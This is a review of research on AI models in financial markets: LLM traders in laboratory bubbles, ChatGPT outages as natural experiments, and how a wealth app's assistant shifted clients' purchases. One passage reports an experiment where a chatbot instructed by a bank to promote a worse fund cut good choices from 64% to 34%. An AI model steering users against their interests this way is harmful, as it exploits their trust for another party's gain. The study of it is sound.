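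The models started to copy once the prompt stated exactly when copying was the best choice. They copied in 47% of all decisions, or somewhat more than half of those where this was the best choice, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A general instruction to maximise profits had little effect. It also made little difference whether each unit was worth nothing or a million pounds.

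Hansen and Lee then used these rates of behaviour to simulate longer markets of 100 rounds. With ordinary AI traders, the price soon reached the true value, even when half the traders were human. With humans alone, it took longer. The AI traders that copied when it made sense to usually brought the price to the true value fastest, but sometimes an early run of wrong hints set off copying that never ended. In at least three quarters of these simulations, the final error was 0.13 or less, but in the worst, the price ended at the wrong extreme, with an error of 99.99.

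These results depend heavily on the traders getting separate hints, and investors who ask the same chatbot are in effect sharing one. If nine traders each act on their own hint, and each hint is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% if all nine act on the same hint.

Changing the colours of the signals in the experiment did produce a shared bias. In the original, a white signal was good and a blue one bad. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, against the usual associations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread every signal. Because most of the signals were correct, a market full of its copies would have pushed the price away from the asset's value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months later, handled the new colours.

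### Bubbles in a share worth exactly $14

In the copying experiment, a trader's profit depends on what the asset turns out to be worth, but in real markets a trader can also profit by selling to someone who will pay more. Vernon Smith and colleagues showed in 1988 that this can lead to bubbles in the laboratory, even when everyone has the information to work out the right price.

Two LLM studies ran nearly the same version of this experiment but reached different conclusions. Twenty copies of one model each start with four shares and $100 in play money. Every round, a share pays 40 cents or $1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5%. After the last round, the organisers buy back every share for $14, so a share is worth $14 throughout.

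*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran 30-round markets with six models and compared them with 19 markets of human traders. It concluded that LLMs generally keep the price near fundamental value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) ran 20-round markets with 14 models and found results from almost perfect pricing to severe bubbles. The table gives the typical gap between the price and $14, calculated as the square root of each study's mean squared error.

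| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | $20.7 | |
| GPT-3.5 | $5.1 | |
| GPT-4o | $0.9 | $5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | | $10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.7 | $4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | $5.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $1.8 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | | $7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | | $0.5 |
| Grok-2 | $4.2 | |
| Grok 3 | | $1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | $10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | $0.2 |
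| DeepSeek V3 | | less than $0.1 |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Even Llama 3.1, the worst model in either study, strayed only about half as far from $14 as the human traders did. Some models did badly in both studies. GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily up in Henning and colleagues' markets, while Gemini 1.5 Pro let it fall well below $14.

The choice of models therefore explains only part of the difference. Both studies included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these models' typical errors were about six times as large in the later study.

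The two studies used different prompts. Ouyang and Sui described each model as a rational participant and told it that the share was worth exactly $14 at all times, which should have helped their traders. Henning and colleagues left the model to work out the value, but warned it repeatedly that anyone who paid more than $14 near the end might get only $14 back. A concrete warning about losing money may restrain buyers better than a statement of the share's value, though neither study tested this.

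The market rules don't convincingly explain this either. Henning and colleagues required orders to be within 20% of the last price, which slows a bubble. But a price rising 20% a round would still go from $14 to $29 in four rounds, and people trading under the same limit produced much larger bubbles. The later study's markets were also shorter, so the traders had less time to earn interest and bid up the price with it.

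Chance may have strongly affected these results. When Henning and colleagues put all six of their models in the same market, the price stayed near $14 in two runs and formed a clear bubble in the third. With so few runs, one bubble can greatly change a model's average.

### Why a model pays more than $14

The models in Ouyang and Sui's markets forecast that recent price rises would continue. If the price had risen 10% in the latest round, their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds were 4–6 percentage points higher. Their trades also matched their forecasts more consistently than real investors' trades usually match theirs.

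Some models bought even though they apparently recognised that the share was overpriced. Each model wrote down its plans, and Ouyang and Sui had another LLM score these notes for signs of 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above $14, the notes contained more reasoning about following the trend and selling to later buyers at a higher price. The notes may not fully explain why a model traded, but they did predict its orders. Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory predicts that arbitrageurs who ride a bubble will also buy overpriced shares to resell at a higher price.

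Whether traders can resell also explains how LLMs can ignore the crowd in one experiment and chase prices in another. The traders in Hansen and Lee's experiment could not resell, so they could not profit from the mood of later buyers.

Past prices can affect how a model trades even when it has little control over its orders. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B decided only whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the order's price and size. The model's prompt included the share's highest price so far and the trader's gain or loss. In markets with these traders, shares near their record high tended to do worse afterwards, as they do in real markets. This pattern did not appear in markets made up only of conventional simulated traders. However, the LLM traders were given unusually large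 orders, so the size of the effect in the simulation is a poor guide to its size in real markets.

A shared prompt can push all these traders in the same direction. Ouyang and Sui added the same instructions to every model's prompt in a market and compared the results with an unmodified benchmark. Their figures, which appear to be average prices, were $17.0 for the benchmark and $22.3 when the instructions encouraged following the trend, an increase of more than a third of the share's value. Instructions to focus on fundamentals instead of past prices lowered the figure to $14.7.

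An investment app that adds its own instructions to every conversation could have a similar influence, so two apps that run on the same model could have opposite biases.

### When sensible models trade against bubble-prone ones

Among these studies, Ouyang and Sui came closest to testing arbitrage when they ran markets that combined 12 copies of one model with 12 of another. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly when trading only with its own copies, so it can stand in for an informed trader. When it traded with GPT-4o mini, the pricing error was well below the error in a market of only GPT-4o mini copies. In some other pairings, the error was about as large as when the more bubble-prone model traded only with its own copies.

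The rules make it hard for the sensible half to correct the price. They own 48 shares and can't sell short, so once they have sold those shares they no longer affect the price. The other half start with $1,200 between them, enough to buy all 48 at $25 each, and the interest on their cash lets them pay more later. Real arbitrageurs are usually less restricted. But the buyback at $14 helps the sensible half, because it guarantees that the error ends on a known date, a guarantee that real shares don't have.

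Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, tested how well a market corrects a wrong starting price. Eight traders, all run by GPT-4o, traded a share worth $28. Two had no particular strategy, two were optimists, two were speculators and two were market makers, who offer to buy and sell at any time. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but when it started at $56 it was still far too high after 15 rounds, and many of the traders' own valuations had stayed high too.

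Lopez-Lira's traders couldn't sell short, so this fits Miller's argument that optimists set the price when others can't bet against them. But other features of the market also favoured high prices. There were two optimists and no pessimists. An ordinary trader started with $1 million in cash and 10,000 shares worth $280,000, so the traders had far more money to buy with than shares to sell. The starting price may also have influenced the valuations, since the traders weren't told the true value.

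The overpricing may not be reliable even in this setting. To illustrate the instructions, Lopez-Lira prints a message sent to one trader in a market that also opened at $56. In that market, the price fell to $28 in the first round and was $29 in the next two. The mix of traders may have been different, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on a single price path.

### Older models and newer ones

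The newest model in any of these simulations is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most are considerably older. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may not make the same mistakes.

In Ouyang and Sui's markets, some newer models priced much more accurately than older ones from the same family. The typical error was $10.7 with Llama 3.1 but only $0.2 with Llama 3.3, and Gemini improved almost as much between versions 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ouyang and Sui also cite a 2026 study by Cartea and colleagues in which models that reasoned for longer were less likely to join a bubble, though some still did.

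A current model could probably calculate a share's value as 0.70/0.05 without trouble, but that is little evidence of how it would value Nvidia, whose future profits nobody knows. A new model that keeps a laboratory price at exactly $14 has shown that it can calculate a value and trade in line with it. Its valuations of real companies may still be wrong in the same way for all its users.

The effect of shared instructions seems more likely to last, because developers train models to follow instructions. Lopez-Lira's traders kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, greater capability did not protect models against false commentary. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the smallest share of correct trades, though with three models and three runs each, that ranking could be luck. Newer models may also be less likely to follow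 commentary that tells them how to trade, which a repeat of the experiment could check cheaply. The repeat could also include traders who know the true value and can sell short, and vary how much money those traders have.

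## What changes in the stock market when ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT sometimes goes down during the trading day, leaving its users without it for an hour or two. These outages help researchers because they can't remove AI models from the real stock market as they can from a simulation. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because it changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was. If a database fault takes ChatGPT offline at noon, any unusual change in trading that afternoon is probably due to the outage. Comparing 2023 with 2022 would be much less informative, because interest rates and investors' moods changed along with the number of ChatGPT users.

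The method works only if the outages have nothing to do with the market. The studies find that trading is unusually quiet during outages, whereas it would be unusually busy if dramatic news were causing them by sending too many people to ChatGPT. OpenAI's incident reports also list causes for 11 outages, including software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none had a plausible connection with share prices.

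### Outages at stockbrokers

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers used the same method on brokers. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2021) compared outages at Robinhood, a trading app that attracts inexperienced investors, with outages at older brokers. When Robinhood went down, orders for the shares that individual investors like became less one-sided, the shares became easier to trade, and their prices fluctuated less. Outages at the older brokers had the opposite effect on all three.

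Eaton and colleagues attribute this to inexperienced investors, who tend to trade the same shares in the same direction at once. Market makers who take the other side end up with large positions they don't want, and they charge for the risk. Other individual investors seem to steady the market. *Retail investors and the pricing of accounting information*, a thesis that uses website outages at large brokers, likewise found that individual investors help prices adjust to earnings announcements. The evidence from options is also mixed. *Retail Option Traders and the Implied Volatility Surface* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) found that during broker outages option prices generally implied smaller future swings in share prices, but long-dated options implied larger ones.

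An outage can calm or unsettle a market, depending on which investors stop trading. When ChatGPT goes down, investors can still trade but lose its advice, so the outage is a more direct test of how AI advice affects prices than a broker outage is. The effect should also be smaller, since few investors are consulting ChatGPT at any given moment.

### Twenty-one outages in two years

He studied 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted between 16 minutes and a whole trading day, with an average of 101 minutes. He divides each outage into five-minute windows and compares every share with itself at the same time of day on the previous five trading days, leaving out days when ChatGPT was also down at that hour. For an outage from 12:41 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close, he compares 40 windows with the same 40 on each earlier day. Comparing shares this way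 removes differences between companies and the usual daily rhythm of trading, which is busiest near the open and the close.

Public trading records don't identify the buyer or seller, so the study infers which trades came from individuals. Brokers often have individuals' orders filled away from the exchanges at a price a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote. A purchase at $50.118, for example, probably came from an individual. The study has 1.56 million observations of 2,340 companies after dropping shares that individuals rarely trade.

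| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Shares traded by individuals | −5.6% |
| Number of trades by individuals | −6.3% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Effective spread (a measure of trading cost) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to a company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Share prices also moved together less during outages. Within an industry, the strongest common movement explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% at other times.

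He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' opinions more alike, and that this effect extends beyond single companies because ChatGPT's answers about different companies draw on the same market commentary. Investors' mistakes then no longer cancel out, as in Lee, Shleifer and Thaler's research on closed-end funds.

The study also offers a reason why shares become easier to trade during an outage. Individuals normally trade slightly against overnight price moves. When a share has risen 1% overnight, their order imbalance is normally about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be, but during outages it is 1.7 points lower. Selling after a rise supplies shares to eager buyers, so the study suggests that ChatGPT distracts people from a habit that helps the market. The pattern holds only for overnight moves, not for returns over the previous day or week.

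### What prices did after individuals sold

People who trade alike may all be right, so He checked whether prices later reversed, as they should after a shared overreaction.

The table applies the study's estimates to a $100 share after a 30% imbalance, in either direction, in individual investors' orders. Each figure is the difference in cents from a share with balanced orders.

| Time after the trades | Net selling, ChatGPT working | Net selling, outage | Net buying, ChatGPT working | Net buying, outage |
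|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 25 minutes | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 day | +2.8 | −13.6 | +2.4 | −2.3 |
| 3 days | +5.9 | −8.6 | +4.8 | −11.6 |
| 5 days | +5.7 | −3.0 | +7.2 | −1.4 |

The first column shows the evidence for shared overreaction. When ChatGPT is working, the price dips after individual investors sell and is higher three days later. During an outage, this recovery disappears, and the estimates even suggest that the sellers were right.

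Part of such a recovery could be the normal reward for supplying liquidity, that is, for trading when others need a counterparty. He therefore split selling into a part that recent returns predict, a part that recent order imbalances predict, and a remainder. The recovery after three days, and its disappearance during outages, are clearest in the remainder. Outages also made less difference for companies with a lot of recent news. The proposed reason is that ChatGPT's answers vary more when it has more material, but shares with more news may simply be harder to misprice.

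The sizes of the fall and recovery don't fit the overreaction explanation well, because a rebound from selling pressure wouldn't obviously be much larger than the fall before it. The recovery over three days is about 20 times as large as the fall in the first five minutes. The estimates leave out any fall during the selling, which may account for some of the gap.

The results for buying fit it even less. When ChatGPT was working, shares that individuals bought kept rising for five days, as expected if the buyers had useful information. During outages, the same amount of buying was followed by a fall over three days, and this difference is statistically stronger than any of those for overall selling. He reports no significant effect of outages on buying, but the study's own estimates include this one. Buying matters more than selling for the danger that a chatbot pushes a favourite company's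 price too high, and the evidence on buying favours ChatGPT.

### How firm the estimates are

Most of the differences in selling between outages and normal times are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. One of the two tests of whether shares move together is also significant only at that level. The results for the remainder of selling and for the comparison by amount of news are stronger.

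A placebo test, which repeated the calculations as if each outage had happened a day earlier, when ChatGPT was working, raises more doubt. The number of trades by individuals still fell by 2.4 per window, more than half the fall of 4.1 in the real outages, although the placebo fall isn't statistically significant. For selling, the difference after five days was larger in the placebo test than in the real outages. Trading costs didn't change on the placebo days, so that finding passed the test.

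Shared advice should make orders more one-sided, but the study found no sign of this. The average imbalance among individuals, ignoring its direction, is about 29%. If ChatGPT makes people trade alike, the imbalance should fall during outages, but it rose by half a percentage point, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The imbalance also fluctuated slightly more during outages, but an imbalance calculated from fewer trades fluctuates more by chance alone, just as ten coin tosses give lopsided results more often than a hundred.

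The evidence that opinions differ more in outages is also indirect. He infers disagreement from turnover, the fraction of a company's stock that changes hands. One measure subtracts turnover in the whole market from individuals' turnover in a given stock. It rose in outages even though individuals were trading less, which suggests that everyone else's trading fell even more. Another measure compares individuals' turnover with the amount expected given how much the price moved. This measure can rise because prices are calmer, even if no one's opinions change.

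The 27.5% fall in market-level volatility is the study's hardest result to believe. Variance is the square of volatility, so the variance of the market's movements would fall by 47%. This would mean that ChatGPT, whose outages reduce individual investors' trading by about 6%, accounts for nearly half the variance of the US stock market.

Unusual control days are a more likely cause. ChatGPT was down from 2 p.m. to the close on December 26, 2024, a quiet afternoon after Christmas. The comparison uses the same two hours on the previous five trading days. One of those days was December 18, among the worst of the year, when the Federal Reserve announced an interest-rate decision at 2 p.m. and the S&P 500 ended about 3% lower. Another was Christmas Eve, when the market closed at 1 p.m., which leaves only four control afternoons, including December 18. Similarly, the control days for the outage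 of March 20, 2023 fall in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

Accidents like these would average out over many outages, but the study has only 21. Because the market has only one level of volatility at a time, those outages and their control days supply at most 126 separate values. The study left out four outages that came during or after major economic announcements on the same day, but that doesn't deal with announcements on the control days. The published checks cover volatility within companies and industries, where the falls held up, but not market-level volatility. When the study left out outages that began before 10 a.m., the effects on overall volatility and on how closely shares move together were no longer significant.

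Outage studies of this kind cannot connect a trade to a conversation, because the data contain no prompts, answers or individual accounts. It is therefore unknown whether the people who stopped trading had been using ChatGPT, or what answers they would have received. Some may also have switched to a rival model, in which case the estimates are too low.

### The same quiet hours, read as lost information

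Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, saw much the same changes but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that volume, price impact and return variance all fell during outages, and they attribute the falls in price impact and variance to a loss of informed trading. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, and He's list has 11 in those months, so the two studies very likely rely on some of the same hours.

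The disagreement is possible because price impact rises whether traders are right or overreacting. Suppose ChatGPT's users read a company's results and buy its shares at $100, and the price goes to $102. The market maker who sold to them has lost $2 a share and will charge more for the next trade. The loss is the same whether the company is now worth $102 or the buyers have overreacted. The measure of price impact covers only the five minutes after a trade, which is too soon to tell whether the buyers were right.

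Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the university where the research took place, reports that trading volume did not drop until about half an hour into an outage. That suggests investors use ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. The drop was larger among institutions than among individuals, and larger for companies that had just published news. These findings fit the idea that ChatGPT helps professionals digest information better than the idea that it sends amateurs after the same shares. The half-hour delay is also a problem for He's study, because a third of its outages lasted less than 40 minutes of trading time.

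The size of the drop in trading volume is uncertain. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of the average, while *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, a later article by Lee from the same university, puts it at roughly 6%.

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) also used the change in each company's trading volume during outages to measure how heavily its investors rely on AI. Share prices were more informative in the long run for companies whose investors relied on it more. These companies may also differ in other ways, so this part of the evidence is weaker than a natural experiment.

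Individual investors may benefit too. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study by Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou. They had ChatGPT rate the tone of 19 years of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Short sellers were already trading in line with these ratings years before ChatGPT existed, presumably because they had similar software. Individuals began to do so almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, but during outages their trades had almost no relation to the ratings.

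That result is better evidence than anything in He's study that investors were consulting the same model, because it links their trades to the ratings the model would have produced. The ratings also helped predict later returns, so these trades were not simply a shared mistake. The predictions may look better than they were, because a model rating a call from 2015 may have learned from its training text how the company fared afterwards. But that wouldn't explain why individuals stopped following the ratings when ChatGPT was down.

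There are signs of the same thing among professionals. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% a year more than others after adjusting for risk, and used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. Another version of the paper puts the gain at 2–4% and finds that the funds' use of AI made prices more efficient. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a longer interruption. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that Italian analysts published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

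LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a newer study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini outages between March 2023 and November 2025. The study addresses two gaps in earlier research. It separates outages at one provider from simultaneous outages at several, when users can't easily switch, and it focuses on outages that coincide with company news and last beyond the market's close. If AI helps investors understand news, prices should respond more slowly during an outage and drift in the same direction for some days afterwards. If AI makes investors overreact, the initial response should be smaller during an outage and less of it should reverse.

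Future studies may have to rely less on ChatGPT outages. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports 51 days of serious disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, of which Claude accounted for 39 and ChatGPT for two.

### More users, and then too many

Both effects may be real, and their balance may depend on how many people use AI. In *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, Jiawei Wang (2026) models a market in which each additional user adds information but also correlated error. In the model, market efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls.

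A simpler calculation than Wang's produces the same hump. Suppose investors who don't use AI share an error that is typically $6 on a $100 share, those who use AI share an error that is typically $8, and the two errors are unrelated. Without AI, investors' average estimate is typically off by $6. If 36% of investors follow AI, that falls to $4.80 because the two errors partly cancel. It is back to $6 at 72%, and rises to $8 if everyone follows AI. In this example, the first investors to use AI make the average estimate more accurate, even though their own error is typically larger than that of other investors.

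Wang then used ChatGPT outages to test for slower price discovery, meaning that prices take longer to absorb information. The test uses the variance ratio, which is the variance of half-hour returns divided by six times the variance of five-minute returns. The ratio is 1 if price moves are unrelated from one five-minute period to the next, above 1 if prices respond to news in several steps in the same direction, and below 1 if they overshoot and turn back. The ratio rose during outages, which Wang interprets as slower price discovery. A rise from 1 to 1.1 would support that interpretation, but a rise from 0.9 to 1 would mean less overshooting, as He's account predicts.

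Wang also used the outages to estimate how exposed each company is to ChatGPT, and followed the companies over time. After ChatGPT's launch, efficiency rose more for the more exposed companies, but the gains peaked about 10.5 months later, around mid-October 2023. Individuals' trading profits improved relative to institutions'.

The number of users at the peak isn't necessarily the most useful number, because ChatGPT itself changed a great deal in 2023, rivals appeared, and investors may have learned to use it differently. Gains can also shrink after a peak without disappearing. But the timing does show that the number of users can't reconcile the two readings of the outages. All eight of Cheng and colleagues' outages came before the peak, as did 14 of the 21 in He's study, which made up three quarters of that study's outage minutes. If Wang is right, most of the evidence for shared overreaction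 comes from months when ChatGPT was making prices more efficient.

Studies that compare the market before and after ChatGPT's launch find some of the same mixed effects. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study in which Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh scored companies by how much ChatGPT could help an ordinary reader with their financial filings. After the launch, orders became more one-sided at companies with detailed and complex filings, particularly orders from individuals, a change that He looked for but didn't find. But trading costs fell at these companies and volatility became steadier, so the one-sided orders did no visible harm. The effect was also stronger for good news than for bad, whereas He's argument depends on selling.

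Similarly, Jenny Stanco and Kee Chung found that after ChatGPT's launch, volatility fell and trading became easier for companies with a lot of available information. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* notes that their comparison is descriptive. Their data run from November 2021 to November 2023 and include the falling market of 2022, so a calmer 2023 would have reduced volatility anyway. Comparing companies with more and less information reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

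Both readings of the outages can be true, but of different people. A fund analyst may use ChatGPT to get through a 100-page filing, while an amateur uses it to decide whether to sell after a bad week. An outage interrupts both uses, and either interruption reduces trading. At present, the evidence favors informed trading, which explains the larger drop among institutions, the role of company news and the rise in prices after individuals bought. The evidence for shared overreaction is mainly a small price recovery after individuals sold. Cheng told Lee that the gains in efficiency come from a relatively small number of users and might not last once everybody uses ChatGPT.

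### Why a two-hour outage can't reveal a year-long error

Even on He's interpretation, the pricing error was brief. The price recovered within about three days of the selling, and the five-day estimates show no further recovery. Arbitrageurs can wait three days without losing their clients or paying much to borrow shares. The mispricings that do the most damage last for months, and studying an outage is a poor way to find them.

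Suppose ChatGPT's users steadily buy a favourite share and push its price $10 above its value over a year. A year has about 1,625 trading hours, so an average outage of 101 minutes interrupts about a thousandth of the buying. At the end of the outage, the price should be about 1 cent lower than it would have been. A $100 share can easily move by a dollar in that time for other reasons, so 21 outages are far too few to detect a 1-cent difference.

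The effect of earlier buying also stays in the price. People who bought on ChatGPT's advice in the spring don't sell just because the website is down for an afternoon in the autumn. An arbitrageur also has little reason to act, since she knows that the service and its users will be back by evening. In De Long and colleagues' pricing equation, the lasting overpricing depends on the errors that investors expect in all future years, and a short outage doesn't change those.

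Comparing each share with itself a few days earlier makes a lasting error even harder to see. If a share was $10 too expensive on Monday, when ChatGPT was working, and still $10 too expensive on Friday, when it was down, the comparison shows no difference.

Wang follows companies for months after the launch, which is closer to what is needed, but a variance ratio measures how prices move, not whether they are right. A share could trade $10 above its value all year and still have a perfect ratio of 1 if its daily moves were unpredictable.

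## Brokerage records: do individual investors follow AI advice and trade alike?

Brokerage records list who bought what and when, so researchers who also have investors' chatbot conversations can match a chatbot's answer to an order, which the outage studies couldn't do. Such matched records are rare, but trading records from before ChatGPT are plentiful. They show how alike individuals already traded, which is the baseline for measuring any effect of AI.

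### Trading alike before chatbots

Barber, Odean and Zhu (2009), in *Systematic noise*, examined 1990s trades by 66,465 households at a large discount broker and 665,533 investors at another large broker. They split clients at random into two groups and compared how much of each group's trading in a given share was buying. The monthly correlation between the two groups' figures was about 0.75. Shares that individuals favoured in one month also tended to stay in favour the next.

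Two individual investors are much less alike than those two groups. Personal quirks cancel within a group and leave mostly what its members have in common. If each group has n investors and any two investors' orders have correlation ρ, the correlation between the groups' average orders is

nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 investors in each group, a ρ of 0.03 gives a correlation of 0.76 between the groups. If chatbots doubled ρ to 0.06, that correlation would rise only to 0.86, but the variance of a very large crowd's average order would double. Researchers could therefore miss a big effect of AI if they looked only at how closely groups of investors move together.

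Barber and colleagues attributed much of the correlation to psychological habits, such as buying recent winners and refusing to sell at a loss. They concluded that taxes, changes in investors' appetite for risk and reactions to institutional herding were not the main causes. The AI-picked portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected were also full of recent winners, so some AI advice may repeat a mistake that individuals were already making together.

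Barber, Odean and Zhu found in *Do Retail Trades Move Markets?* (2009) that this kind of buying preceded poor returns. They used very small trades in the 1980s and 1990s as a stand-in for individuals' orders, after checking that the two matched well. Shares that small traders bought heavily over a year returned 4.4 percentage points less in the following year than those they sold heavily. Over a week the pattern was the opposite, with heavily bought shares still rising the next week and reversing only after several weeks.

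That delay before prices fall weakens one argument from the outage studies. In one of them, shares kept rising for five days after individuals bought them while ChatGPT was working, which looks like informed buying. But in the older data, similar rises often came before a fall, and five days is too short to tell whether the gains lasted.

Prices reversed faster after buying by Robinhood users. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz, 2022) used counts of how many users held each stock between 2018 and 2020. On a typical day, ten stocks received 35% of these users' net buying, compared with 24% among individual investors in general. The stocks they bought most intensely had often jumped by more than 10% that day, and they then lost 4.7% relative to comparable stocks over the next 20 trading days.

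The app's design was part of the cause. Robinhood showed all its users the same short list of the stocks that had risen or fallen most that day, and they bought both kinds. Investors who didn't know one another placed the same orders because they had seen the same list. A popular chatbot could coordinate investors in the same way.

### Prompts matched to purchases

Researchers had already studied what investors ask. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant combined a survey of over 2,000 individual investors with more than 40,000 questions to a brokerage's chatbot. Baldinger also had the answers and the investors' later trades, apparently for the first time. The data come from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. They cover 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and the investors' linked brokerage and retirement accounts over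 several years. (Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and reports no financial interest in it.)

The assistant might have taught investors to diversify, led them to pick more shares by making companies easier to research, or flattered them and changed nothing. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), a post by Baldinger's doctoral adviser, reports that investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of answers. When the investor hadn't named a share, about 90% of its recommendations to buy were for funds. Both ChatGPT and Gemini showed this preference for funds.

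Investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. That is a high rate for financial advice, but it probably includes purchases that would have happened anyway. Someone who puts part of every fortnightly pay cheque into an index fund would seem to follow any recommendation to buy that fund.

Baldinger's main estimate deals with this by comparing each investor's purchases before and after they first used the assistant. Investors started at different times, so those who hadn't started yet show what would have happened without the assistant. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. After investors started using it, the share of their new purchases that went into index funds instead of individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points, from about 33% to about 41%.

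The increase appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later. Investors' purchases also had 11–14% less company-specific volatility and lower fees. Their purchases had not been drifting towards funds before adoption, which makes it less likely that the assistant attracted people who were already changing. But someone who decides to sort out her finances might start using the assistant and buy her first index fund in the same week, so a comparison based on when people chose to adopt can't fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of that decision.

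Baldinger also calculated how much expected return investors give up by diversifying badly, given the risk they take. Adoption cut this loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, or $430 on a $100,000 portfolio. For investors with the least diversified portfolios, the loss fell by 1.01 points. These figures come from a model of risk and return, so users' actual profits may not have risen by this much.

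### One edit to the instructions

A change at Mezzi provides stronger evidence that the advice itself mattered. An app built on an AI model usually sends the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every user's question. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote its system prompt to encourage the model to recommend specific shares and funds by ticker symbol, and in January 2026 it reversed the change.

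The proportion of answers that explicitly recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33% under the new instructions and fell to 6% after the reversal. Funds' share of investors' purchases rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by 8. Users didn't choose the timing of these changes in instructions, so a sudden interest in personal finance can't easily explain both movements.

An edit like this matters more than millions of separate errors because it shifts every user's choices in the same direction. Suppose an app has 10,000 active users, and each user's monthly fund share varies by 40 percentage points for personal reasons. If those reasons are unrelated across users, the average share varies by only 40/√10,000 = 0.4 points. An instruction that adds 8 points to everyone's share moves the average by the full 8, twenty times as much. If the users buy $1 billion of investments a month, the edit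 redirects $80 million of that.

According to Gupta, the edit instructed the models to name specific tickers, and the models' own preferences determined which tickers most users saw. A developer could therefore unintentionally strengthen a shared bias by making a model more willing to name tickers. If the models had preferred technology shares, the same instruction might have directed users' money to them.

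Seasonal habits could account for some of the rise and fall, because the new instructions were in force for only about a month around the turn of the year, when many Americans sell losing shares to reduce their taxes or add to their retirement accounts. Investors' purchases also moved by the same amount each time, even though the proportion of answers with a recommendation rose by 15 percentage points and then fell by 27. Perhaps some users had set up regular purchases in December and left them running.

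A bank could use such instructions for its own benefit. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling participants that the bank had money at stake made no difference, so disclosure may not be enough to stop a biased adviser from influencing its customers' orders.

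An app's private instructions create noise-trader risk for arbitrageurs. Even an arbitrageur with a Mezzi account learns of a change only once the new advice is already reaching users. The January reversal also shows that the flow of purchases can change direction within weeks.

### When everyone buys the same index fund

Vanguard's Total Stock Market ETF (VTI), which holds nearly every listed American company in proportion to its market value, made up 54% of the assistant's recommendations. Two recommendations picked at random would both be VTI about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54).

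Personalised advice did little to stop investors from trading alike. They were more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, but other personal details had no detectable effect. One user may have learned that she owned too much Tesla and another that he owned too many bank stocks, but both could have been told to buy VTI and placed the same order.

Gupta suspects the preference comes from Reddit, where Vanguard's funds have a large, enthusiastic following. Gupta also worries about "mode collapse", the tendency of AI models to give everyone the same answer. Whether that is a danger here depends on what people would otherwise have done with the money.

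Suppose an investor sells $1,000 of a fashionable share and buys VTI, a fund that tracks the whole US stock market. If the company makes up 7% of the fund, $70 goes back into its shares and $930 goes into the rest of the market. When many people do this, the fashionable share becomes cheaper relative to other companies' shares. If stock-pickers had made it too expensive, the uniform advice to buy the fund has corrected part of the error.

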